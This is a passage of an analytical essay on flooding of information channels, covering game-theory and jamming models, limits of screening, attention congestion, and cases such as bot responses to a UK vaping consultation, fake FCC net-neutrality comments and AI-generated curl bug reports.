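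Generative AI probably also has both effects, since it helps people find and check information but makes distortion cheaper. We can't tell from the model which side of the threshold we are on, because there is no obvious way to measure $c$, the cost of shifting what people see by a given amount. This cost differs from the price of a message. Sending a thousand times more messages for the same money might do little to shift what people see in a well-filtered channel.

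The media outlet in Vaccari's model told the truth when lying was easiest, but only because it had already got the policies it wanted. By contrast, a politician who benefits from people being wrong always has a reason to distort the facts.

### When manipulation backfires

In the simplified version, the politician gains from manipulation. After subtracting its cost, he gets 0.58 when $c$ is 1 and 0.77 when it is 0.3, compared with 0.50 if he could not manipulate. In a 2018 draft, Edmond and Lu also described a case where he loses from manipulation, which happens when it remains fairly costly and citizens care a great deal about acting alike, as protesters and bank depositors do.

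*Information Manipulation and Social Coordination* (2017), apparently an earlier version of the work, explains why. People who want to match one another rely on their shared prior beliefs, including any mistakes in them. Manipulation can make people respond more strongly to their own signals, so those mistakes matter less.

We can add this motive to the stripped-down version. Suppose citizens put 80% of the weight on matching others and 20% on matching the truth, the noise variance is 0.02, and $c$ is 3. Manipulation then raises their average squared error by about 7%, but it leaves the politician about 4% worse off, because he loses more from the distortion than he gains. Like Holmström's manager, he can't just stop, because the citizens would still expect him to manipulate. He would do better to give up the power to manipulate, for example by handing the official statistics to an independent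 office.

Kyriazis and Lou found another way manipulation can be wasted. In their model, a government knows how strong it is and can spend resources to look stronger. Each citizen sees a noisy version of the government's report and attacks if the government looks weak. Very weak and very strong governments report honestly, while those in a middle range all report the same strength.

If citizens have little to lose by attacking the government, exactly the same governments survive as would have survived without manipulation, although some of them have spent resources on it. If citizens have a moderate amount to lose, manipulation saves some governments that would otherwise have fallen. If they have a lot to lose, no government manipulates. A government's private knowledge, combined with noise, therefore makes successful jamming possible but doesn't guarantee it.

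These results assume that every unit of distortion costs the same, including the first. Kyriazis and Lou conjecture that jamming would always work if the first small distortion cost almost nothing and each further unit cost more. AI-written messages seem closer to that case than paid commenters were, so the reassuring half of their result may not apply to floods.

### Uncertainty about senders and about other readers

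So far readers have known what the sender wants. When they don't, rival senders can create confusion. In William Minozzi's 2011 theory of political jamming, the public can't observe the preferences of two competing elites, and one of them may send a message designed to leave the public unsure which one has told the truth.

A message from an expert who is right 90% of the time should multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio of 9. If an opponent who looks equally reliable asserts the opposite, the odds go back to where they started. Knowing that one of the two is misleading her doesn't help the reader unless she can tell which. The opponent has cancelled the expert's message with a single message, without persuading the reader of anything. Volume becomes useful if she trusts a claim more when several apparently independent people make it, because the opponent then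 has to supply as many voices as the other side.

Even if one reader recognises the flooding, others may not. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) models citizens who want to support their government if it performs well and if others support it. Some of them don't realise that propaganda has inflated the news of its performance. The rest do, but they may still support the government because they expect the credulous citizens to. Propaganda can therefore change most people's behaviour without changing their beliefs, which is enough for a government that wants to prevent a protest.

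*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) goes further and assumes that every citizen takes what he sees at face value. It defends this assumption partly as a simplification and partly as a description of people overwhelmed by conflicting stories. The assumption seems fair for someone scrolling through a feed, but less so for an agency whose staff have dealt with floods before.

Educating credulous voters about manipulation may help voters choose better candidates, but it may also drive their political attitudes further apart. Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024) found this trade-off when they studied an election in which some voters ignore the possibility of manipulation.

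### Does easier fact-checking make senders vaguer?

Easier fact-checking should make people harder to confuse, but Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) argue in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* that it can also lead a sender to reveal less. In their model, the sender decides in advance how much to tell the public. It may stay silent, but any claim that people can verify has to be true. Members of the public then decide whether to check, which takes some of them more effort than others. They reason that people are more likely to check bold claims, so a sender facing more fact-checkers prefers to be vague. As checking gets easier still, they expect the sender to turn to falsification and finally to repression.

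Their own formulas fit this reasoning poorly. If a reader thinks a claim has probability $\mu$ of being true, the benefit of checking it is $\mu(1-\mu)$. This is 0.25 for an undecided reader and 0.09 for one who is 90% sure, so a vague message gives people more reason to check than a bold one. The sender's payoff is also highest when the public is certain of the truth, so a sender free to choose would reveal everything, whether checking was easy or hard. Lukyanov and Safaryan's 2026 version has the same formulas.

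Lukyanov and Safaryan's rule that verifiable claims must be true limits what the sender can do, and their final result relies on it. But the general claim that easier checking produces vaguer messages remains a conjecture. They cite earlier work by Matysková and Montes in which a sender facing a single reader may reveal more, to discourage the reader from investigating.

### What radio engineers know about jamming

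Engineers have studied literal jamming for decades, and they usually assume that the jammer is intelligent and the receiver knows its strategy. Tamer Başar published a solution to one such game in 1983. A sender transmits a number, a jammer adds its own signal, and the channel adds ordinary noise. The sender and the jammer each have limited power. The receiver tries to minimize the squared error in its estimate of the number, and the jammer tries to maximize it.

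Akyol, Rose and Başar (2013), in *On Optimal Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel*, describe a version in which the jammer knows the number that the sender wants to transmit. The obvious attack is to transmit its opposite and cancel part of the signal. To prevent this, the sender flips the sign of each transmission at random, following a list of flips that the receiver has and the jammer doesn't. A jammer who tries to cancel the signal will then strengthen it half the time. Its best strategy is to ignore what it knows and transmit random noise. The resulting error is

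$$\frac{V}{1 + S/(J+N)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the number, $S$ the sender's power, $J$ the jammer's power and $N$ the variance of the ordinary noise.

If every quantity except the jammer's power is 1, the error without a jammer is 0.50, as it was for the citizens. A jammer with the same power as the sender raises the error to 0.67. The jammer needs more than 14 times the sender's power to raise it to 0.94, the level the politician reached when $c$ was 0.3.

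Akyol and colleagues extended the result beyond normal distributions. The best noise may then have a different shape, which the jammer chooses so that the sender and receiver can do no better than scale their numbers up or down. *Writing on a Dirty Paper in the presence of Jamming* (2014) covers a jammer who knows about other interference on the channel, and finds that this knowledge doesn't help the jammer either. Edmond and Lu's politician, by contrast, depends on knowing the truth, and no secret shared between the citizens and an honest source stops him from using that knowledge.

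A jammer can do much more damage when the sender and receiver have no shared secret. Information theorists study this with arbitrarily varying channels, whose behaviour an adversary can change from one symbol to the next. Suppose the sender uses a public codebook to turn each message into a long string of numbers, and the receiver sees the sum of the sender's string and the jammer's. The jammer picks another message at random and transmits its string. Even a receiver who can work out both messages can't tell which one came from the sender, so it will be wrong about half the time, even with longer strings or better decoding.

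Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan proved in 1988 that, when the jammer's power has no limit, only this sort of imitation can stop all reliable communication over such a channel. If the jammer can't imitate the sender, some code will get messages through, though perhaps slowly. The sender and receiver can defeat the imitation by using a secret shared in advance to choose a codebook at random, so that a string from the wrong codebook looks like noise.

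The flooder who added 200 responses to the agency's consultation imitated honest input in much the same way. It made the count look the same whether A or B was right, so no way of counting could tell which was right. In the standard version with normally distributed noise, a radio jammer needs at least as much power as the sender to shut the channel completely, but the flooder needed only a fifth as many responses as the honest public because honest respondents disagreed and largely cancelled one another out.

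In other respects the agency is better off than the radio receiver, because it has separate responses rather than only a combined signal. It can ring some of the people who sent them or look for evidence elsewhere. The flooder also may not know the right answer. If it picked A or B at random and added all 200 of its responses to that answer, it would produce a tie half the time and an 800 to 400 lead for the right answer the other half.

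Shared secrets are harder to arrange in public life because the agency doesn't know in advance who will write. It could post single-use codes to randomly chosen households and count only the responses that carry one. This would exclude even convincing responses from a flooder without codes, but it would also exclude sincere responses from anyone who had not received a code.

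## What does volume do when nobody can read everything?

So far the agency has been able to count every response to its consultation. Many readers of a flooded channel need to know what each message says but have time to read only some of them. A random flood hardly affects a full count, but it can make a sample almost worthless.

### Counting and reading

As before, 1,000 honest respondents each have a 60% chance of naming the right option. A flooder adds 9,000 responses that choose between A and B at random. On average, the honest responses give the right option a lead of 200. The random responses nearly cancel out and typically leave one option ahead by about 95. That is rarely enough to overturn the honest lead, so a full count still picks the right option about 98% of the time.

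Suppose an official reads 50 randomly chosen responses and goes with the majority. Without a flood, she is right about 93% of the time. With the flood, only about five of the 50 responses are honest, and she is right about 56% of the time. The table uses the normal approximation.

| Random responses added | Honest share | Full count is right | Sample of 50 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | almost always | 93% |
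| 4,000 | 20% | 99.8% | 61% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 98% | 56% |
| 99,000 | 1% | 74% | 51% |

With 9,000 random responses added, the official would have to read about 5,200 responses, roughly a hundred times as many as before, to be right 93% of the time again. The number she needs to read grows with the square of the dilution, and the random responses cut the honest share to a tenth.

The full count holds up only because the flood is random. If all 9,000 responses in the flood backed the same option, they would outvote the public. Counting also doesn't help a reader find a fact. Suppose one engineer writes that option A would block the ambulance route to a hospital. A sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including her letter when there are 1,000 responses, and a 0.5% chance when there are 10,000. A flooder can therefore bury one true message even while the count stays accurate.

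### Twenty careful checks

A language model can read all 10,000 responses, but someone may still have to find out whether the people behind them exist. Suppose the agency's staff can check 20 responses, and each check shows whether the response is honest. If they choose the 20 at random, about two will be honest. If they follow those two when they agree and flip a coin when they don't, they will get the right answer 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one honest respondent.

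A quick screen helps a lot. If it passes 90% of 1,000 honest responses and 10% of 9,000 fake ones, 900 of each get through, so about ten of the 20 responses checked are honest. The majority of those ten is right 73% of the time. With a perfect screen, all 20 would be honest, and the majority would be right 81% of the time.

The flooder can then learn what the screen detects. If 80% of the fakes pass, 7,200 of them join the 900 honest responses, and only about two of every 20 responses the agency checks are honest. That is about the same share as before the agency used the screen, even though the flood is no larger.

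To do the same damage with crude fakes, the flooder would have to send 72,000 of them instead of 9,000. That may be affordable when a model writes them, but volume is easier to counter than imitation because screening works much better against crude fakes. Suppose the agency adds a second screen that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. About 11 of the 20 checks would then find honest responses if the flooder sent 72,000 crude fakes, but only two or three would if it sent 9,000 good imitations that pass the second screen as easily as the first.

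Editors at scientific journals have still been able to partly sort the growing volume of submissions at first look. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) cites a finding by Gartenberg and colleagues that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and editors were much more likely to reject these without sending them to referees. This shows that editors could tell many of the manuscripts apart, but not that they judged each one correctly.

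Better imitation would take that ability away. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors who use AI to polish their papers. Each gains an advantage over authors who don't, but when all of them use it, the overall acceptance rate stays the same. Editors are worse off because reviews become less informative about which papers are good.

### How far can a screen stretch a small budget?

*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) derives limits on how much a low-effort screen can help a reader who can verify only a few items. The reader screens $K$ items and carefully checks at most $B$ of them. A fraction $p$ of the items would be informative if checked, and the rest would reveal nothing about the question. The screen gives only a noisy indication of which items are worth checking, and doesn't answer the question. Its quality $J$ is the information, in bits, that the screening result carries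 about whether an item is informative, so a useless screen has a $J$ of zero.

However the reader uses the screening results to choose, the expected share of informative items among those checked can't exceed

$$p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{JK}{B}}$$

The first term is what the reader would get by checking items at random. The second is the most that screening can add. If each informative item supplies $I$ bits about the question when checked, the total reduction in the reader's uncertainty is at most

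$$I\left(Bp + 0.59\sqrt{JKB}\right)$$

This reduction is the "epistemic throughput" in the paper's title. Because of the square-root term, screening four times as many items, or using a screen with four times the $J$, can at most double what screening adds. The paper also proves that the simple policy of checking the highest-scoring items achieves the same square-root growth when the screen is weak and $K$ and $B$ grow in proportion.

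In the consultation, the screen's $J$ is 0.21 bits against crude fakes and 0.005 bits against good imitations. If the agency could make 1,000 checks, the theorem would limit the honest share of checked responses to 96% against crude fakes and 23% against good imitations. The screen achieves 50% and 11%. With only 20 checks, both limits exceed 100%, so the formula is a poor guide to what a reader can achieve with very few checks.

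In that case, the benefit of screening depends on how far the best scores stand out from the rest. Suppose the budget is fixed and the reader screens more and more items, always checking those with the highest scores. The table gives the average score of the checked items, in standard deviations above the mean, for a screen whose scores follow a bell curve and for one whose scores have a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution with exponent 4), which makes extremely high scores more common. When the screen is weak, the increase it produces in the share of useful checks is proportional to these averages.

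| Items screened per check | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 25 |

With a bell curve, the average grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $K/B$, so screening a thousand times as many items little more than doubles it. The consultation's pass-or-fail screen does even worse. Once 20 responses have passed, further passes don't help, because the screen can't identify the best of them.

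Scores for how sincere a letter sounds would probably follow a bell curve, since many letters sound fairly sincere and none sounds overwhelmingly so. Scores have a heavy tail only if an occasional item contains something that nearly proves it is genuine, such as a complaint with a case number that matches the agency's records.

### Where a flooder would attack

The theorems assume that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. You notes that adversaries can make records whose screening features mimic the truth, but leaves such adversaries out of the model. A flooder could interfere with nearly every quantity in the model.

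Volume lowers the honest share, $p$. In the consultation, raising the number of crude fakes from 9,000 to 99,000 would cut $p$ from 10% to 1%. The product $JK$, which determines how much screening can add, would barely change, rising from about 2,100 to 2,500 bits. Under the theorem, a finer screen could therefore still make up for the volume by using a stricter threshold. Good imitation, by contrast, would cut $JK$ to about 48 bits even with no additional messages.

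This reasoning assumes the agency can screen everything. If people screen at ten seconds per response, 10,000 responses take 28 hours and 100,000 take 278 hours. Past some point, the extra responses go unscreened and $K$ stops growing as more arrive.

The flooder can also shrink the budget $B$ by making each fake slower to check, for example by attaching a long report with plausible references. Doubling the time per check halves the number of checks. If the checkers rely on web searches, the flooder can plant pages that support its fakes in a data void, so that even a careful check reveals less.

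Checking only the top scores also lets a flooder use up all 20 checks by producing 20 responses that outscore all the others, however many honest responses there are. To protect itself, the agency could use half its checks on random picks from everything that passed the screen. Against crude fakes plus those 20 top-scoring fakes, the ten random checks would still find about five honest responses. When nobody is attacking, though, some checks would go to less promising responses.

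### Decoys in the control room

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes attackers who trigger large numbers of security alerts so that the people monitoring a computer system miss the real attack. The name comes from the denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer with pointless requests in much the same way that these alerts overwhelm a person's attention.

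Huang and Zhu's follow-up paper, *RADAMS* (2021), gives the example of a nuclear power plant. An attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing a reactor's temperature. The failed logins set off so many alerts that the operators do not respond in time to the one about the temperature.

The model shows why such attacks can work even if the operator never mistakes a decoy for the real thing. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate $\beta$, each takes a time $d$ to inspect, and the operator switches to every new alert as it appears. She finishes an inspection only if nothing arrives in the meantime, which has probability

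$$e^{-\beta d}$$

If an inspection takes 15 seconds and alerts arrive every 30 seconds on average, she finishes 61% of them. If they arrive every five seconds, she finishes 5%. Only the product $\beta d$ matters, so sending alerts twice as often has the same effect for the attacker as making each take twice as long to assess.

She can do better by ignoring most of the alerts. Suppose software mutes the next three whenever she starts an inspection. With alerts every five seconds, her chance of finishing rises to 65%. She looks at a quarter of the alerts but finishes inspecting 16% of the total, three times as many as before. Muting too many is a mistake, because the real attack may be among them. In one of Huang and Zhu's examples, the total risk is lowest when a moderate number of alerts are muted.

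In their later simulations, software that learned which alerts to mute cut expected losses by up to 20%, depending on how common decoys were. When a decoy cost the attacker a tenth as much as a real attack, more decoys always did more harm, and muting no longer helped once decoys made up over 80% of the total. When a decoy cost half as much, the attacker did best with a roughly even mixture of decoys and real attacks.

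These results come from simulated operators, with assumed costs and inspection times, but they suggest that cheaper decoys can push a defence past the point where it works, as well as adding to the workload. Fakes already make up 90% of responses in the consultation, although an agency with no deadline can set a response aside and return to it, which a control-room operator often cannot do.

### Attention as a shared resource

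Economists studied overloaded readers long before generative AI, mostly through advertising and junk mail. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a reader's attention as a common resource, like a fishery open to anyone. Each sender considers its own chance of being read but ignores that its message makes others less likely to be read.

In their model, a reader opens $\varphi$ of the $n$ messages, chosen at random. A sender that would earn $\pi$ from being read expects to earn $\pi\varphi/n$ from a message, and sends one if this exceeds the cost. Suppose there are 1,000 firms whose profits from being read are spread evenly between \$0 and \$1, and a reader who opens 200 letters. If a letter costs 20 cents, 500 firms write and each has a 40% chance of being read. If the cost falls to one cent, about 950 firms write and the chance drops to 21%.

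A tax can then benefit the senders as a group. When a letter costs one cent to send, the firms' combined profit is about $95. A 19-cent tax would bring the number of letters back to 500, and profits plus tax revenue would total $145. The least profitable firms would lose, but those with more to gain from being read would face less competition.

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, explained that raising the cost of sending helps because it shifts screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. He found conditions under which a tax leaves every sender better off, for example when the revenue goes back to them. But knowing that its messages are worthless gives a flooder no reason to hold them back.

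An advertiser loses money on letters that nobody opens, so congestion drives some advertisers away. *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (Anderson and de Palma, 2012) presents a later model in which the total volume of advertising reaches an upper limit. These models don't fit a flooder that profits from the clutter itself, because congestion gives it no reason to stop.

Suppose someone adds 9,000 letters to the mailbox in the example, when sending a letter costs one cent. Each letter's chance of being opened falls to 2%, and only about 520 firms still find it worth writing. The reader still opens 200 letters, and about 11 of them are real.

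A reader who expects this would probably open fewer than 200. Van Zandt fixed the number of messages a receiver can process, but Anderson and de Palma let the reader decide how many to examine, based on what the average message is worth. They described a "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good. Senders with the most to gain from being read crowd out those whose messages are more useful to the reader. In the extreme case, the remaining messages aren't worth opening and the channel shuts down. Their main conclusions didn't change when the reader first sorted the mail into "no" and "maybe" piles.

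Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, also accounted for the effort of screening. As proposals get easier to send, the reader at first benefits from the wider choice. Then average quality falls, and she has to work to find the good ones. Eventually screening isn't worth the effort, and she picks at random. In the consultation, the agency would then be back to two honest responses in 20, even if its screen still worked.

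A single sender can cause this deliberately. Persson considered a company legally required to disclose an unattractive feature of its product. The company complies but surrounds the disclosure with details about irrelevant features, so the buyer learns no more than she would have without the law. If regulators insist on simple language, the company can make the product itself more complicated. Kopp describes the same tactic in the long evidence given to Australian legislators.

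Even useful alternatives can help someone who wants to hide a fact. *Displacement, Not Obstruction* (bin Oslan and Şener, 2025) describes a government that can make one news source harder to follow, while a second, less informative source stays free and independent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that something has gone wrong, and that the better source would reveal it half the time and the second source 30% of the time. The better source alone gives a reader a 20% chance of learning about the problem. If she already follows the second source, the better one adds only 14 percentage points, so the government needs to create less inconvenience to make her drop it. She can still be better off with two sources than with one. But a government that wants to distract her can use honest material on other subjects instead of lies, because that also takes up her time.

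### AI content as congestion

Recent models apply these ideas to AI-generated material that nobody means as an attack. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, assumed that each consumer loses

$$\beta\ln(1+\eta D)$$

from a volume $D$ of AI content, where $\beta$ measures how much clutter bothers people and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. Cheaper AI lowers prices but increases $D$. If $\beta$ is small, people gain from every increase in AI content. If it is larger, they gain at first and then lose, and Zhang and Zhang recommend a tax on volume.

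The result follows almost directly from the assumption, since a strong enough dislike of clutter will outweigh any fall in prices. They assumed the size of the loss instead of deriving it from how people search, and they did not estimate $\beta$ from behaviour. With the logarithm, each additional item also does less harm than the one before. That may be realistic for a shopper who stops scrolling after two pages, but the harm to an operator facing decoys can grow suddenly once alerts arrive faster than she can inspect them.

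*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) puts more weight on whether people can tell good content from bad. Creators make an effort only if readers notice and reward it, so more exposure doesn't necessarily improve quality. This agrees with the screening example, where imitation cancelled the benefit of a good filter.

AI can also increase the supply of careful checking. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models both effects at journals. A flood of AI-written submissions lowers the chance that a paper gets an intensive review, while AI assistance lets journals do more of these reviews or makes them more accurate. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger. In the consultation, the agency would need 90 checks instead of 20 to find ten honest responses among the good imitations. AI assistance that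 made each check four or five times faster, without making it less reliable, would cancel out the flooder's gain from imitation until the flooder sent more responses.

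## What happens when institutions' intake channels are flooded?

In autumn 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care was in much the same position as the agency in the running example. It asked the public about a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and about several curbs on vapes that appeal to children. The eight-week consultation drew 118,756 responses. The department attributed 90,835 of them (76%) to bots and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

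### How the department spotted the bots

The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) gives few details about how the fraudulent responses were submitted. Their data was "incompatible with the survey flow" that people follow when they fill in the form by hand. Many responses were also duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. The department has not explained what it meant by survey flow. It may have meant that a person has to click through the form page by page, whereas a script can send answers straight to the server and skip most of the pages.

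Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, two public health researchers, studied the flagged responses for an October 2026 paper in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their paper the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the department first refused their request for all the responses because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request for the bot responses, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and finally released the answers without the technical data.

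All but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions. Over 99.9% of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and in almost all of them the respondent reported hearing about the consultation on social media.

Without the technical data, Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. It is hard to believe that 90,000 people independently chose to answer the same three questions, but a campaign website that advertised on social media and submitted a response for each visitor who clicked could have left a similar pattern. The department called the responses "unambiguously" automated and may have evidence that rules out that explanation, but it has not published any.

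Among the genuine respondents who answered the question about disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% did not. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions. These percentages imply that about 27,000 genuine respondents answered the question. Around 16,500 fake responses would therefore have been enough to make the two sides equal, and the sender submitted more than five times that many.

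Since this flood was one-sided, any response in favour of restrictions was almost certainly genuine. To judge how opinion was divided, the department also needed to know how many of the roughly 95,000 opponents were real. It could have got some idea from the comment boxes, which were empty in every flagged response.

The flood seems to have had very little effect. The department published its analysis within ten weeks of the consultation closing, and the government later banned disposable vapes. If the flood had gone undetected, the ban might still have gone ahead, since a consultation is not a vote, but ministers would have had to explain why they were overruling four-fifths of respondents.

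### Were they AI bots?

The Guardian and Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, described the senders as AI bots. Maani and Gilmore do not say in their paper what technology produced the responses. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and could have done so twenty years earlier. The form had 27 boxes for comments of up to 300 words each, and the sender left them all blank, although ChatGPT had been available for almost a year.

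In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to tell the fake comments from the real ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the government which comments to remove.

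However, better writing doesn't hide how a response was submitted, which is how the UK department caught the bots. An AI agent that fills in the form in a browser, as a person would, should leave fewer such traces. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", a limit that applies to every case in this section.

Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and consistent direction suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point out that the tobacco industry has tried to manipulate consultations before. But they say the information they received isn't enough to identify the source, the intent or any commercial sponsor. The consultation gives some reason not to assume a tobacco company was responsible. 64% of the respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry and answered the question supported restrictions on disposable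 vapes. The department did not ask about links to the vaping industry, which had more to lose.

### When real people send a company's text

In 2026, Philip Morris used AI in a consultation on new EU tobacco rules. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes an investigation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer. The company put up posters in tobacco shops with a code that customers could scan to open an online tool. The tool asked multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text, which customers could send to the European Commission. People in the Netherlands sent these texts more than 700 times. The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026) says that British American Tobacco uses a similar tool.

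The Commission received 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified about 30%, or nearly 20,000, as AI-written. This doesn't show that Philip Morris's tool wrote them, because some people surely used an ordinary chatbot to express their own views, and detectors make mistakes.

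DutchNews calls the texts fake citizen responses, although citizens did send them. Philip Morris denied steering the responses and told Torbidoni (2026) that it was "committed to facilitating participation". A group of Dutch lung specialists objected that the tool helped people argue against the rules but offered nothing to those who supported them. That seems a stronger complaint than fakery, because if a company makes it easier for only one side to respond, the count will misstate public opinion even if every respondent is sincere. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*, the Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded the company, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising.

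Campaigns of this sort are much older than chatbots. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns.

### Fake comments from both sides

The largest known flood of a government comment system also happened before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

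Large broadband companies had funded a campaign that spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit real people, often with gift cards or prize draws, but several of the firms instead faked people's consent. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though she thought the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

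On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. Unknown senders added about 1.6 million more, also in favour of keeping the rules.

The fake comments were therefore split almost evenly, at about 8.5 million against 9.3 million. James's investigators, who could require companies to hand over documents, found that rivals were responsible, each trying to win. Someone who saw only the totals might have suspected a single flooder trying to confuse the FCC.

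The industry campaign paid about 50 cents per comment. AI would not have saved it much, because it was paying mainly for names and consent, and the text was boilerplate.

In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao showed that a flooded set of public comments on net neutrality could still be informative. He grouped the comments by meaning and traced 1.3 million of them to a single template with interchangeable phrases. About 800,000 comments belonged to no large group, and more than 99% of these were in favour of keeping net neutrality. That figure probably overstates support for the rules, because people who write their own letters tend to care more than those who sign someone else's. It also leaves out the many sincere people who sent form letters.

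The FCC repealed the rules anyway. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance, so having more comments would probably not have helped either side.

The FCC also mistook real people for attackers. Its comment site broke down in May 2017, and officials blamed a denial-of-service attack. The agency's inspector general later found that the traffic came mainly from viewers of John Oliver's television show, after he urged them to comment.

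### A few dozen names in Ohio

It takes far fewer fake messages to disrupt a small channel than a large one. Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Before a hearing in January 2026, one of its executives went through the public comments and found at least 34 from opponents who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county (Kowalski, 2026, *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*). Dozens of other opponents were anonymous.

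The company had an obvious interest in discrediting its opponents, but journalists at Canary Media also searched for the names in voter records and an online directory, according to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*. They could confirm only one of the names, and an email to that person bounced.

This is good evidence that many of the names were false, but weaker evidence of a single organiser, since a resident who doesn't want to quarrel with the neighbours might also make up a name. Neither account shows that AI wrote the comments, and one person could write a few dozen short comments in an afternoon without it.

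The state's power siting board refused the permit, finding that the project "fails to serve the public interest" (Kowalski, *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*). The board acknowledged the suspicious comments but based its decision on opposition from local governments. The fake comments may therefore not have affected the decision, unless they had influenced the local officials. By August, Ohio's regulators had done little about the problem, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

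### Eighty-four overloaded services

Most of the documented strain that AI puts on public services comes from people making ordinary requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects cases in which AI appears to have overloaded a service by making requests more numerous or more complex. This category is broader than noise flooding because it includes senders who gain nothing from the overload.

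The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including courts, benefits and freedom of information. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected, and further rounds of automated research and review collected evidence on them. A person then decided which cases to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence of a matching change in demand, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. In total, 84 cases in 11 countries met all three conditions.

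Schmitz and colleagues say the dataset can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. They collected only positive cases. Only 25 of these have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT came out. Changes in the law or the economy can also increase court cases or benefit applications.

They argue that so many officials and outside sources in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake. This argument has some force, but the sources are not fully independent. Officials everywhere have read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may prefer blaming chatbots to blaming its own management.

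In 87% of the cases, language models helped people write legally sophisticated text, which those people then usually submitted themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents operating government websites on their own, though they note that officials would find this harder to notice, particularly on forms with little text.

Requests became longer and more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with both happening in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Longer letters reduce the number of cases a judge can get through, just as slower inspections reduced how much the operator facing decoys could get through.

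British public bodies describe the same trend. Kommersant (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, quotes a senior Labour Party caseworker who says AI is involved in half the emails her office receives. She described such emails as a trickle in 2024 and an avalanche now.

A court can't read only a random sample of claims, as an agency running a consultation could with responses, because every claimant is entitled to a decision. Even so, Schmitz and colleagues judged the effects so far to be moderate. Governments responded in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures such as guidance, limits on access or AI tools for sorting requests.

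Only a few of the 84 cases involved organised hostile campaigns, such as mass requests for information or mass challenges to names on US voter rolls. Others involved individuals trying to cheat, for example by using AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits in Brazil.

### False and true bug reports

Software developers invite anyone to report security flaws, and they have to take each report seriously because a single real flaw may let attackers in. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into billions of devices, began paying for such reports in 2019. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

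The share of reports that were genuine fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed much of this on AI-generated reports that described convincing but nonexistent flaws. Three or four volunteers typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report. If one report in 20 is genuine, that comes to at least 30 hours of work for each real flaw.

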